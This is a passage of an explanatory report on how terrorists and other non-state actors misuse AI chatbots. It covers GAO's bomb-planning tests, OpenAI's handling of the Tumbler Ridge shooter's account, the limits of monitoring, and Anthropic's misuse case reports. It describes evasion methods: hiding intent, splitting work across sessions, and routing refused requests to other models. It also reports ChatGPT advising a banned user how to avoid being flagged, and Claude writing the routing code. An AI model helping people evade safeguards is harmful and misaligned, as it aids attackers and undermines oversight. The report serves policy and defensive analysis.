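SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, said that it moderates some accounts differently. GAO had used paid accounts based in the United States, which the company considers less risky than free or foreign ones. This may be reasonable for most customers, since payment makes a person easier to trace, but it doesn't distinguish an American extremist from any other paying customer. SpaceXAI said it had since trained its models to refuse requests with criminal intent even when the user hides it.

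OpenAI gave the most detailed reply. It reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and, according to FedScoop, said that three of them, less than 1 per cent, fell short of its policies. Walsh said that one company, which he didn't name, had gone through more than 300 prompts with GAO and found that about a third of the responses were harmless, a third were refusals and a third were safer than what the investigators had asked for. He was unimpressed because the investigators had still got the information they wanted.

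If OpenAI's count is right, the investigators got a usable plan even though ChatGPT's failure rate was very low. The three bad answers may have contained most of the important details. Or the investigators may have built much of the plan from answers that OpenAI considers acceptable, in which case ChatGPT could follow its policies perfectly and still help an attacker. The published accounts don't show which happened, and OpenAI had asked GAO to clarify where the details in the plans came from.

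OpenAI then gave its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, the requests that had produced the 325 responses. OpenAI says Astra generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, and that it refused the requests that had led to the three bad answers. IBTimes UK notes that the report did not independently verify this. Even if the result is accurate, replaying old requests is an easy test for a safeguard, because real attackers can change their approach after each refusal, as GAO's investigators could with the older model.

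The companies were slow to act against the accounts. One suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat histories, and GAO couldn't tell whether the deletions were safety measures or mistakes. By the time an account is suspended, the user may already have a plan, but a provider that notices the conversation before the attack can still warn the police.

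### A playbook or a first barrier?

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, requested the investigation and is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. She said a terrorist can log on and in less than 12 hours "walk away with a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack. She wants companies to strengthen safeguards before they release their models, make regular updates, and tell law enforcement when users break the law.

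Hassan's description goes further than the evidence, since the investigators contributed their own experience and nobody tested a novice. But someone who thinks the chatbots' help was modest could still support her proposals that companies fix known weaknesses and tell the police about people who appear to be planning a bombing.

Homeland Security Newswire treats the chatbot as a weak first barrier and says that how much its failure matters depends on the defences behind it, most of which it considers unfinished. Walsh told Cybernews that a chatbot can't go to the store for an attacker. Someone with a plan still has to obtain materials, build something that works and avoid arrest, though both bomb plans included advice on evading the police. Walsh expects AI agents, which can act as well as advise, to take over more of the practical work.

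On this view, GAO's result is evidence against one defence but reveals little about the overall danger, because the investigators stopped at the planning stage. That is a fair limit on the finding, but it does little to support the safeguards, which must make some difference of their own to count as a nonproliferation measure.

### Why biology gets more protection

The UK AI Security Institute's experts often found models much easier to jailbreak on other subjects than on biology. GAO did not test biology, so its result can't show whether the protections differ in this way. GAO's 12 hours also can't be compared with the institute's times, because the 12 hours cover producing a whole plan, while the institute measured only the time to find a jailbreak.

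Companies have reason to guard biology more closely because an infectious disease can spread far beyond where it was released and kill far more people than a bomb. A model could become much better at helping with homemade bombs without reaching any of the capability thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI set for biological and chemical weapons.

Expert help is also scarcer in biology. People made bombs from published information long before chatbots existed, so an attacker whom a model refuses may find the same information with a search engine. There are few skilled virologists, and a model that could replace one would give an attacker help that is much harder to find elsewhere.

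Planning for a conventional attack is also harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because much of it consists of questions about places, dates, travel and shopping that millions of people ask for innocent reasons. Anthropic could launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and still have a useful product, but a general-purpose chatbot can't refuse to discuss public buildings or electrical equipment.

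For these subjects, providers depend more on judging what the user intends. OpenAI told GAO that its models should refuse when the context points to an illicit purpose, even if the same information would be acceptable in another context. This lets hunters, novelists and electricians get answers, but it gives an attacker a strong reason to hide the purpose. Walsh thinks current technology can't work out the motive behind a question. A classifier that blocks a whole area of virology is less vulnerable to a false story because it doesn't depend on the user's reason for asking.

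OpenAI has begun to block some questions about conventional weapons more broadly. Engadget's *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms* reports that the company will restrict practical information about weapons and security systems for teenagers, even when they show no sign of violent intent. It is also tightening the rules on detailed reconstructions of past mass attacks for users of all ages. Adults with an ordinary interest in weapons keep more access than teenagers do, and so does an adult attacker who appears to have only that interest.

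### Does this order of priorities make sense?

Terrorists mostly use bombs and guns. The Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 killed 168 people, while the anthrax letters of 2001, the deadliest biological attack in American history, killed five. If companies set their priorities by what terrorists have done so far, they would put conventional attacks first.

The case for putting biology first depends on an event that hasn't happened. Suppose, for illustration, that better safeguards against conventional attacks would save 20 lives a year, and that better biological safeguards would cut the yearly chance of a million-death epidemic by one in 10,000. The biological safeguards would then save 100 lives a year on average. If they cut the chance by only one in 100,000, they would save ten, fewer than the conventional safeguards. Nobody can measure such small probabilities well enough to tell these cases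 apart.

Still, the usual practice of putting biological weapons ahead of bombs seems right for the most expensive and intrusive safeguards. An epidemic could kill so many people that even a small reduction in its likelihood may be worth a lot of inconvenience to biologists, and the knowledge needed to cause one is harder to get elsewhere than knowledge about bombs. Similar safeguards against bomb-making would inconvenience many more honest users and might keep little from an attacker who can search the internet.

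But this doesn't justify leaving the safeguards against conventional attacks as weak as GAO found them. A bombing or a grid attack can also pass the thresholds for deaths and damage that some AI laws set. And since the investigators used common techniques, companies could make such planning harder by training their models to resist those techniques, without making the models refuse whole subjects. A skilled attacker might still get past the safeguards another way, but many people who want to build a bomb are not skilled at attacking AI systems.

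## Can a provider spot an attacker among its users?

A provider can sometimes spot an attacker among its users. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar for use connected with violence, but it did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, five of them students at the local secondary school. The case shows that a provider's monitoring can identify a dangerous person without preventing an attack. It is little evidence of whether safeguards keep technical knowledge from attackers, because she used a gun.

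### From an automated flag to a police report

Usage monitoring starts with software, because no company could pay people to read the conversations of hundreds of millions of users. A classifier can flag a conversation even if it doesn't block the answer, and the provider can then look at the rest of the account. A question about a school's opening hours is unremarkable on its own, but it may matter if the same user has spent a month asking about shootings. A provider can also look for accounts that share a phone number, payment card or device, which helps it catch people who return after a ban.

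Human reviewers then read what the software has flagged. Ann O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the reviewers of Van Rootselaar's account had to decide whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. Breaking the rules was enough for a ban. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports that OpenAI required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others" for a referral. CADE Project's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that the model directs suicidal users to helplines and that OpenAI doesn't automatically refer them to the police.

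A provider can also warn competitors about a user it has banned, but the warning is useful only if they can recognise the person, who may have signed up with a different email address.

Police can also ask a provider for user data. Under a policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI (2025) gives governments user data only in response to valid legal process, or in an emergency when it believes someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Police can use such requests to investigate a suspect, but they will rarely have one before an attack.

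### What went wrong before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar's account, and its reviewers read the conversations. About a dozen employees then debated what to do, according to UNN's *New details emerge in the Tumbler Ridge mass murder case*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Some urged managers to warn the authorities, but the managers decided against it. O'Leary's explanation is that the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning". But the magazine Mother Jones later reported that the account had discussed an attack on a famous shopping mall, according to Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*. If so, the reviewers knew of a possible target, though perhaps not a date or method.

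The ban didn't keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who come back, but the company found her second account only after her name became public. Mother Jones reported that, on the second account, ChatGPT advised her on how to avoid being flagged again. The magazine also reported that ChatGPT had described to her how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, though it is unclear from the published summaries which account she was using. OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment on that report.

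OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so reviewers can refer a user to the police even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, means and time. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary says the company would refer the June 2025 account if it found it today, but that is easy to decide now that the user has killed eight people. She didn't say how many other accounts the new criteria would send to the police, or how many of those users would never have hurt anyone, which would be a better test of the criteria.

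### Why most alerts are false

These numbers matter because attackers are so rare. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that one in 10 million of them is planning an attack, which makes 120 people. Nobody knows the true figure. Suppose also that a detector flags 95 per cent of the attackers and 0.1 per cent of everyone else. The chance that a flagged user is an attacker is

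p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where *p* is the share of users who are attackers, *d* the share of attackers the detector flags, and *f* the share of other users it flags by mistake. The first row of the table shows the result. The other rows show what happens if the detector makes fewer mistakes, or if the provider waits for a second flag on the same account.

| When the provider acts | Attackers flagged | Others flagged | Chance that a flagged user is an attacker |
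|---|---|---|---|
| One flag, 0.1% false-flag rate | 114 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 10,500 |
| One flag, 0.001% false-flag rate | 114 | 12,000 | 1 in 106 |
| Two flags, 0.1% rate, mistakes unrelated | 108 | 1,200 | 1 in 12 |
| Two flags, 0.1% rate, a tenth of the mistakes repeated | 108 | 120,000 | 1 in 1,100 |

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert, reviewing 1.2 million alerts would take 5,000 people a 40-hour week. With the lower false-flag rate, 50 people could review the alerts in the same time.

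Waiting for a second flag seems to help greatly only if the detector's mistakes are unrelated, and in practice they won't be. A crime novelist or a virologist may trigger the detector every week for the same innocent reason. The last row shows how much of the benefit disappears if just a tenth of wrongly flagged users are flagged again. A different kind of evidence is more useful than a repeat of the first. Someone who asks about weapons, expresses hatred of a particular school and has returned after a ban is much more worrying than someone who has asked about weapons three times. Waiting also risks missing an attacker who needs only a few answers, since they may never trigger a second flag.

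Human reviewers can remove many of the remaining mistakes. Suppose they see the 12,114 alerts in the second row, dismiss 99 per cent of the harmless users and refer 90 per cent of the attackers to the police. The police would then receive a very useful list of about 223 reports, 103 of them about real attackers. But equally accurate reviewers who started with 1.2 million false alerts would report 12,000 harmless people. These accuracy rates are generous, because reviewers have only the conversations to judge from, and many people write violent things that they never act on.

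People planning a biological attack are presumably much rarer than people planning a shooting. If there were 12 attackers instead of 120, all the odds in the table would be about ten times worse. But very few users ask for detailed help with dangerous viruses, so the provider could concentrate on a much smaller group. Most of them would be scientists and students, and the provider could check many of them with their employer or university.

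OpenAI's published criteria for violence may suit a shooting better than a weapons project. Someone who spends a year learning to grow a pathogen may be dangerous long before an attack is imminent, and may no longer need the model by the time it is. A provider therefore needs a separate rule for suspected weapons projects that doesn't depend on imminence.

### What monitoring cannot see

Each company sees only what people do on its own service. According to CityNews, Van Rootselaar also used the gaming platform Roblox to take part in a virtual shooting spree, and posts attributed to her appeared on a website devoted to gore. Anyone who had seen this activity and her ChatGPT conversations would have had more reason to worry than OpenAI did. An attacker can deliberately create the same problem by splitting a project across several accounts or providers, so that each part looks like coursework.

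Identity checks would make it harder to return after a ban or run several accounts, because the provider could match documents rather than email addresses. The provider could also tell the police whom to look for. When OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might refer users to the police, Futurism asked how the company could know their precise locations. But an attacker can borrow or steal an identity, or use a competitor that doesn't check. Checking everyone would also exclude people without documents and link every private question to a name. It makes more sense to require identity checks for the most dangerous capabilities than for ordinary uses such as homework help. Anthropic and OpenAI already require them for such capabilities through their programmes for vetted users.

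Monitoring is also weaker when the provider doesn't retain conversations, as is the case under some business customers' agreements. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but reviewers can't look for patterns across several weeks of conversations. Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, which would still cover only part of a project that lasts months. No provider monitors the open-weight models that people run privately.

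### Does a provider have to tell the police?

OpenAI made its decision about Van Rootselaar under its own rules, but courts may still rule that it had a legal duty to do more. British Columbia sued the company in California on 21 September 2026, alleging that it should have alerted the police, and survivors and victims' families have also sued. The cybersecurity specialist David Bruno points out in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* (2026) that nobody has yet established legal responsibility or shown that a report would have prevented the attack.

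The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they learn of something that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life. It is less clear how far this duty applies to a private conversation with a chatbot.

Canada's proposed Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to reduce the risk that their products encourage violence, and to respond when a user expresses an intention to cause serious harm. Bruno describes that response as directing the user to human help, but The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* interprets it as referring the conversation to a crisis service, which could include the police.

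On police reports, the bill would only require companies to disclose their criteria for notifying the police, if they have any, which suggests that a company could have none and still comply. However, a new regulator could issue guidance on when to contact the police, according to GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms*. Companies that break the law could face fines of up to 20 million Canadian dollars or 5 per cent of their worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. To avoid such a fine, a cautious company might report more people than the guidance recommends.

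Bill C-34 is not yet law. A parliamentary committee was still hearing witnesses on 1 December 2026, including the law professor Michael Geist, who published his remarks in *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act* (2026). British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, also wants changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable. Robert Diab, another law professor, says existing offences and the bill would be enough (CityNews, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

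### The privacy objections

Mistakenly reporting a user can do more harm than mistakenly refusing one answer, because it can bring the police to an innocent person's home. OpenAI gave this as a reason for its high threshold for reporting users, saying that an unannounced visit can be distressing. Futurism also raised the possibility that malicious people could exploit the system for "swatting", in which they pose as someone else and make violent threats so that armed police raid that person's home.

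The Epoch Times article also warns of self-censorship. People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, but some may stop asking for help with violent thoughts if they believe the police could read the conversation. That could make an attack more likely if the chatbot would have persuaded them to see a doctor.

These are good reasons not to report every disturbing conversation, and Bruno thinks doing so would also overwhelm the police. They are weaker reasons not to report the few users who seem to a trained reviewer to intend serious violence and to have begun planning it. The police can also make discreet enquiries before visiting anyone, which would reduce the harm from mistakes and false threats.

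Bruno also complains that nobody outside the company can examine a private threshold. Publishing the exact criteria would help attackers avoid meeting them, but a company could publish how many people it refers to the police and what share of those reports the police consider serious. Those figures would help attackers very little. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's new criteria are too strict or too loose.

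The Canadian AI Safety Institute is reviewing OpenAI's practices. In September 2026, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents connected with the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and OpenAI has asked a court to review the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The company may have sound legal reasons for the challenge, but for now much of what the public knows about its decision comes from OpenAI itself.

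### Does being logged put attackers off?

The cases providers publish can't show whether monitoring deters attackers from using chatbots, because someone who decides not to ask a chatbot for help never appears in its records. Van Rootselaar returned to ChatGPT after her ban, so losing an account did not deter her. But she may not have known that people had read her conversations or had considered calling the police, and we can't infer much about other people from one determined person.

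The threat of punishment also does little to deter attackers who expect to die. They may still care about being stopped beforehand, so monitoring can deter them only if they believe the provider will notice them in time and report them. They have little reason to believe this if the provider bans people without reporting them.

If logging makes honest people censor themselves, as privacy critics fear, it probably makes some attackers more careful too. The most careful may switch to a search engine or an open-weight model. Logging is therefore most likely to deter people who fear arrest but lack the skill or equipment to run a capable model themselves.

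## What have violent groups and other non-state actors been caught doing with AI?

Providers have caught lone hackers using AI to rob dozens of organisations, and engineers in Yemen using it to design missiles. Police have found that bombers consulted chatbots, and former members of Boko Haram have described asking chatbots about explosives. Reported cases involving biology are much less common. In the best-documented ones, the users were working scientists, most of them apparently state-backed, and the company that caught them doesn't accuse them of planning harm.

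That company, Anthropic, describes the cases in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users worked with Anthropic's ordinary models, which are, from least to most capable, Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. None of the cases involved the more capable Fable and Mythos, except for one attempt to copy a model through its answers. But Fable had been on public sale for less than three months when the period ended, so people had had little time to misuse it.

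### Scientists who hid where they were

Anthropic describes five biological cases. It withholds the names of the researchers, institutions and countries, because naming them could put people in danger.

| Research | User | Claude models | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus | Researchers planning work at a military institute, through a reseller's platform | Not named | Blocked the original requests |
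| Adapting bird flu to mammals | A researcher outside the United States | Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5 | Kept the user on weaker models |
| Immune evasion in the smallpox family of viruses | A reseller's customer, for a state-associated laboratory | Opus 5 | Let the work through |
| An atlas of animal venoms | A researcher in a state-supported programme | Not named | Let most of it through |
| Redesigned toxins | A researcher in a national programme | Not named | Let most of it through |

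The chikungunya case best shows the limits of a safeguard that binds only one provider. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with researchers' grant application for gain-of-function work on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. Gain-of-function work gives an organism a new or stronger property, which can help develop vaccines or make a virus more dangerous. Anthropic's investigation found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in regions where the company doesn't offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through the United States so that it appeared to come from there, and used a service that kept no record of the conversations.

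The platform's developer knew that Claude's refusals annoyed the scientists, so the software sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts and helped take down the networks that relayed the traffic. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities. The developer then wrote a test that failed if a sensitive request reached Claude instead of a more permissive model. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer had described it as a fix for excessive refusals.

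Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests, and the researchers took them to another company's model, which Chan calls safety arbitrage. Anthropic can't see how much the other model helped, so nobody outside that company knows whether the block hindered the researchers.

The safeguards made more difference in the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used only weak models because the classifiers on Anthropic's better ones block this kind of work. Anthropic estimates that Claude mostly provided clerical help with data analysis and study planning, and that a stronger model would have contributed much more. In the smallpox-family case, a stronger model, Opus 5, drafted a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the design of the experiments. The classifiers didn't intervene because the stated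 aim was to weaken a virus, although the same understanding could help someone strengthen one.

The two toxin researchers met little resistance either. Anthropic says this was intentional, because it designed the classifier to stop novices making known weapons, not to judge original research on molecules that may become painkillers. One of the researchers asked Claude to keep the identity of the substances vague in official progress reports. The request looks suspicious, though a scientist may have many reasons for discretion, and Anthropic says it doesn't assert that any of these people intended harm. Anthropic also cites Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme. Most of its thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research, which shows that even an honest researcher may not know what the work is for.

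None of the five users looks like a terrorist, partly because of how Anthropic chose them. It regards open malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user, and picked people whose requests looked harmless one at a time. The five cases therefore leave out lone extremists who ask outright for a weapon. Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It says the cases are not evidence that Claude is bringing a biological threat closer.

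A reseller that hides a virologist's location and identity can do the same for any paying customer, including a terrorist group. The group would not need to know how to evade Anthropic's controls itself.

### Missiles and drones

Of Anthropic's six conventional-weapons cases, three come from China, two from Russia and one from Yemen. The Yemeni case is the closest to terrorism. A cell in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket and longer-range missiles, one with a stated target range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Anthropic doesn't name the group behind the cell. The Houthis, an armed movement that the United States lists as a terrorist organisation, control much of that area, but the location alone doesn't prove they ran the cell.

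The cell used Claude in place of software engineers. It ran several copies of the model at once, with one writing guidance code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. The safeguards blocked many requests, but the cell got others through by hiding what the software was for and splitting the work so that no single session showed the whole project. It test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon. By the time Anthropic banned it, though, the cell had built simulation tools that ran offline without Claude, so it could keep using them after the ban.

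One of the Russian cases involved people whom Anthropic takes to be freelancers, with ties to a regional university. They set out to build a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards. They claimed state funding, which Anthropic could not verify. They used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance programming, so a reviewer checking one at random would probably have found nothing wrong.

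The other four cases seem to have served states. Users in China worked on a defence against torpedoes, software for suppressing air defences (with targets in Taiwan as its default scenario), and intelligence about microwave weapons. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy restricted goods through third countries, mostly through price enquiries and tender documents that looked routine individually.

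In all four cases that involved building weapons, the users already had the hardware and knew how to use it. Claude did work that would otherwise have needed programmers. That is less help than turning a novice into a rocket engineer, but armed groups have few skilled programmers, and nonproliferation relies partly on skilled people being scarce. Anthropic has since launched classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but published no figures on how well they work.

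### Hacking on somebody else's account

The strongest evidence that AI has changed what non-state actors can do comes from cyber attacks, where there are identifiable victims and stolen data. In spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist broke into at least 14. The stolen data included records of party donors and members, and a mailbox of 15,000 messages. The activist also built a dark web search service where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted movement by name, which could expose those people to violence as well as embarrassment.

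The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys. An API key is a string of characters that a customer's software sends to the provider to prove which customer is making a request and should be billed. Customers accidentally leave keys in public code and phone apps, and criminals search for them in bulk. A thief can use the model for free and resell the key. The more serious problem for safeguards is that the provider's records show the real customer's name. An identity check doesn't help when someone other than the verified customer is using the key, and banning the account punishes the victim of the theft.

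Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money to keep it private, also took one victim's AI key and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. In one break-in they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. In another, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

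A Russian-speaking criminal tricked an AI company's automated test system into revealing its keys, then tried the same approach on about thirty other AI firms in four days. The attacker wanted to get hold of a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but every attempt to do so failed. Anthropic says all the stolen keys in these cases came from its customers and that nobody broke into its own systems.

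Anthropic concludes that unsophisticated attackers can now carry out sophisticated attacks. This is an expert judgement, since Anthropic did not compare these people with similar hackers working without AI, but it is believable given that one person broke into 14 organisations in a few weeks. The methods were mostly familiar, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, although the activist also exploited an undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress. Humans still picked the targets and decided how to profit, but they no longer needed a team.

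None of these hackers was trying to kill anyone. Their campaigns show that a group with modest skills could now attempt more than before, but not how many violent groups want to.

### What providers choose to publish

OpenAI has described its models' effect on hackers differently from Anthropic. Between February 2024, when it began reporting on malicious networks, and October 2025, it disrupted more than 40 of them, and it said its models had given them no new offensive capabilities, according to Dataconomy's *This is the kind of request that gets you banned by OpenAI* (2025). The banned accounts included some that OpenAI tied to suspected Russian-speaking criminals who wanted help with malware. Both companies may be right, because a model that gives criminals no new methods can still help them attack more targets. OpenAI's statement is also eleven months older than Anthropic's, which is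 a long time in this field.

OpenAI's report of February 2026 dealt largely with deception. Claims Journal (2026) mentions a dating scam that probably defrauded hundreds of Indonesian men a month, and an account linked to Chinese law enforcement that planned a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. Google has published a tracker of attempts to copy its models. In July 2026, Microsoft described a method of spying on hotel guests through the wireless network. Anthropic had seen a Russian espionage group develop this method with Claude's help. The companies' reports cover such different subjects that nobody can use them to work out whose models criminals misuse most.

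These reports also can't show how common any kind of misuse is. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical ones. In a separate study of cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic examined only the 832 banned accounts it knew enough about to assess. That sample probably omits users the company banned quickly, and certainly omits those it never noticed. If next year's report contains twice as many weapons cases, the cause could be more misuse or more investigators.

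When the September report came out, one user of X complained that Anthropic's claims "cannot be verified" (The National, 2026). This is largely true, since only the company has the logs. Anthropic also has an interest in the findings, because the biological cases support its policy of reserving the best biology models for vetted customers, and the banned accounts make its monitoring look good. But outsiders can check some of the report. Microsoft's account of the hotel attacks partly supports one case, and All Eyes on Wagner, a group of independent investigators, supplied the tip that led Anthropic to one of the propaganda operations. The report also includes details that embarrass Anthropic, such as Claude writing the code that sent forbidden questions to a competitor, and these deserve more trust than the company's general conclusions about what AI makes possible.

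### The questions that ChatGPT users asked about biological weapons

Some evidence of misuse became public without the provider choosing to release it. On 25 July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that, since the summer of 2025, hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons and poisons. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, some users got step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high school biology student could follow. The company had classed GPT-5 as high-risk in biology in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding bad answers. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, for fear of blocking health researchers.

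These failures occurred in everyday use of the product, and no test by hired experts can reproduce them. Biology and counterterrorism experts who reviewed the exchanges judged some answers "deadly accurate", according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). However, GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, describes similar tests of chatbots and cites experts who cautioned that a chatbot alone doesn't suddenly make complex biological weapons easy to produce.

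It is also unclear how many of the hundreds of users were serious. Some may have been testing the system, as journalists and researchers often do. OpenAI suspended the accounts but reported none of them to the authorities, and American law did not require it to. Not reporting them was a mistake if any of the conversations looked like preparation. A provider can't search a house or interview a neighbour, so without a report, nobody was in a position to find out which users were serious.

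OpenAI typically referred only 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, which summarises an earlier Wall Street Journal article. Some employees wanted to refer more, but the legal team argued for users' privacy. A bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities and safety incidents within seven days. It may not require them to report a suspicious user whose questions the model refused.

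### Attackers who consulted a chatbot

Police and court records are better evidence about violent people, because investigators start from an attack or an arrest and then look for chatbot use. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. *Las Vegas Cybertruck Explosion Linked to Suspect’s Use of ChatGPT*, published by The Media Line, reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and the legal limits on buying them. The local sheriff knew of no earlier case on American soil of someone using ChatGPT to help build a particular device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given publicly available information along with warnings.

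In January 2025 a Cybertruck rented by a US soldier who had asked ChatGPT about explosives blew up outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The explosion came from petrol canisters and fireworks, so the chatbot's help seems to have mattered little, and he could probably have learned as much from a search engine. In May 2025 a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. His questions to an AI chat program about explosives were described in a federal criminal complaint against another man, whom prosecutors accused of sending him the chemicals. The chatbot may have saved him some reading, but he still had to obtain the chemicals.

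AI's help may have mattered more in India. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an online watchdog with United Nations support, found that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell had researched bomb-making with ChatGPT before a deadly explosion at the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025. Indian police also arrested a doctor in 2025 over an alleged plot to poison people in several cities with a plant toxin. Inc. cites an Indian newspaper's report that officials recovered evidence from his ChatGPT history. Of the known cases, this is the closest to a biological attack. However, a doctor has more relevant training than most plotters, and a record of his questions doesn't show what he could have done without ChatGPT.

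Chatbots can also help with parts of terrorism that don't involve weapons. In August 2026 a 22-year-old man went on trial in England charged with preparing acts of terrorism, which he denies. Axadle's *Man on trial in UK over alleged bid to join Islamic State* reports the prosecution's claim that he travelled to Somalia, failed to find anyone who could get him into Islamic State, and then asked a chatbot for help. Safeguards against dangerous biology or explosives would not have applied to such a request.

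Extremist plots involving generative AI are becoming common. *“Tell me how to make a bomb” Terrorist use of conversational AI*, an October 2026 analysis from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, counts at least eleven in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. Police in Montreal arrested one of the latest suspects, a teenager, in August 2026 over an alleged plan to attack a school. But more than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so we should expect many plotters to be among them, just as most plotters use a phone. The count shows that terrorists have adopted the technology, but not that it has made them more dangerous.

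Some reports use the idea of AI assistance more loosely. MS NOW's *New Year’s incidents highlight the rise of AI-enabled terror* groups the Las Vegas explosion with the truck attack in New Orleans on the same day, because the FBI said the New Orleans attacker had worn Meta's AI-enabled glasses. The article gives no indication that he took advice from an AI model.

### Boko Haram's AI units

Former Boko Haram members told Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich that both main factions used AI for weapons, tactics and security, and to review missions afterwards. She held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in north-east Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. ADF Magazine names ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek among the tools and reports that the group had specialised AI units and internal training. Until recently, specialists had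 little evidence beyond what jihadist groups left online, and thought the groups used AI mainly for propaganda and recruitment.

The fighters thought AI helped them. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," one told Juelich, as quoted in Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* mentions advice on newly captured weapons and on explosives carried by drones. One former member of Islamic State West Africa Province, an offshoot of Boko Haram, said the group had learned from AI to send smaller, better-coordinated units into battle instead of large crowds of fighters. If he is right, this is one of the few known cases in which a chatbot changed how a terrorist organisation fights.

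The advice could also be disastrous. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* describes how the same offshoot used AI to copy a motorcycle stunt from a film so that its men could jump over trenches. Eighteen fighters died in training and eight made the jump. A group that can't tell good advice from bad may suffer serious losses by following bad advice, and a mistake with a pathogen would be harder to notice than a failed jump.

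Unlike logs, interviews rely on the accounts of former fighters, who may exaggerate, misremember, or credit AI with improvements that came from experience. Graig Klein, a terrorism specialist at Leiden University, said in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that the interviews supported what his own research had begun to find, so it is unlikely that the fighters made everything up. France 24 puts the latest interviews in mid-2025, while the Washington Examiner says they continued into 2026. Either way, the interviewees had already left the group, so they may have been describing safeguards that companies have since replaced.

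A newer test suggests that the problem persists. Tech Against Terrorism sent more than 2,300 requests, modelled on real terrorist use, to 27 AI models. DW reported in July 2026 that 32 per cent of the requests drew "genuinely usable" information. ICCT instead describes the result as a third of the models giving helpful answers, which would mean that the other two-thirds gave none. In either case, a terrorist could choose the most helpful model.

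Juelich's interviews are too narrow to support ICCT's further conclusion that terrorist groups can easily get past all the safeguards on chatbots. Boko Haram used AI for conventional purposes, so its members had no reason to test the classifiers that guard biology, which in the best-defended systems have taken expert testers hours to get past. Some members told Juelich that the group had once considered mass-casualty weapons, and she reasonably warns that terrorists may seek AI's help with chemical and biological ones. An organisation that already trains its people to use chatbots would have some experience to build on.

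## Do open-weight models make the safeguards pointless?

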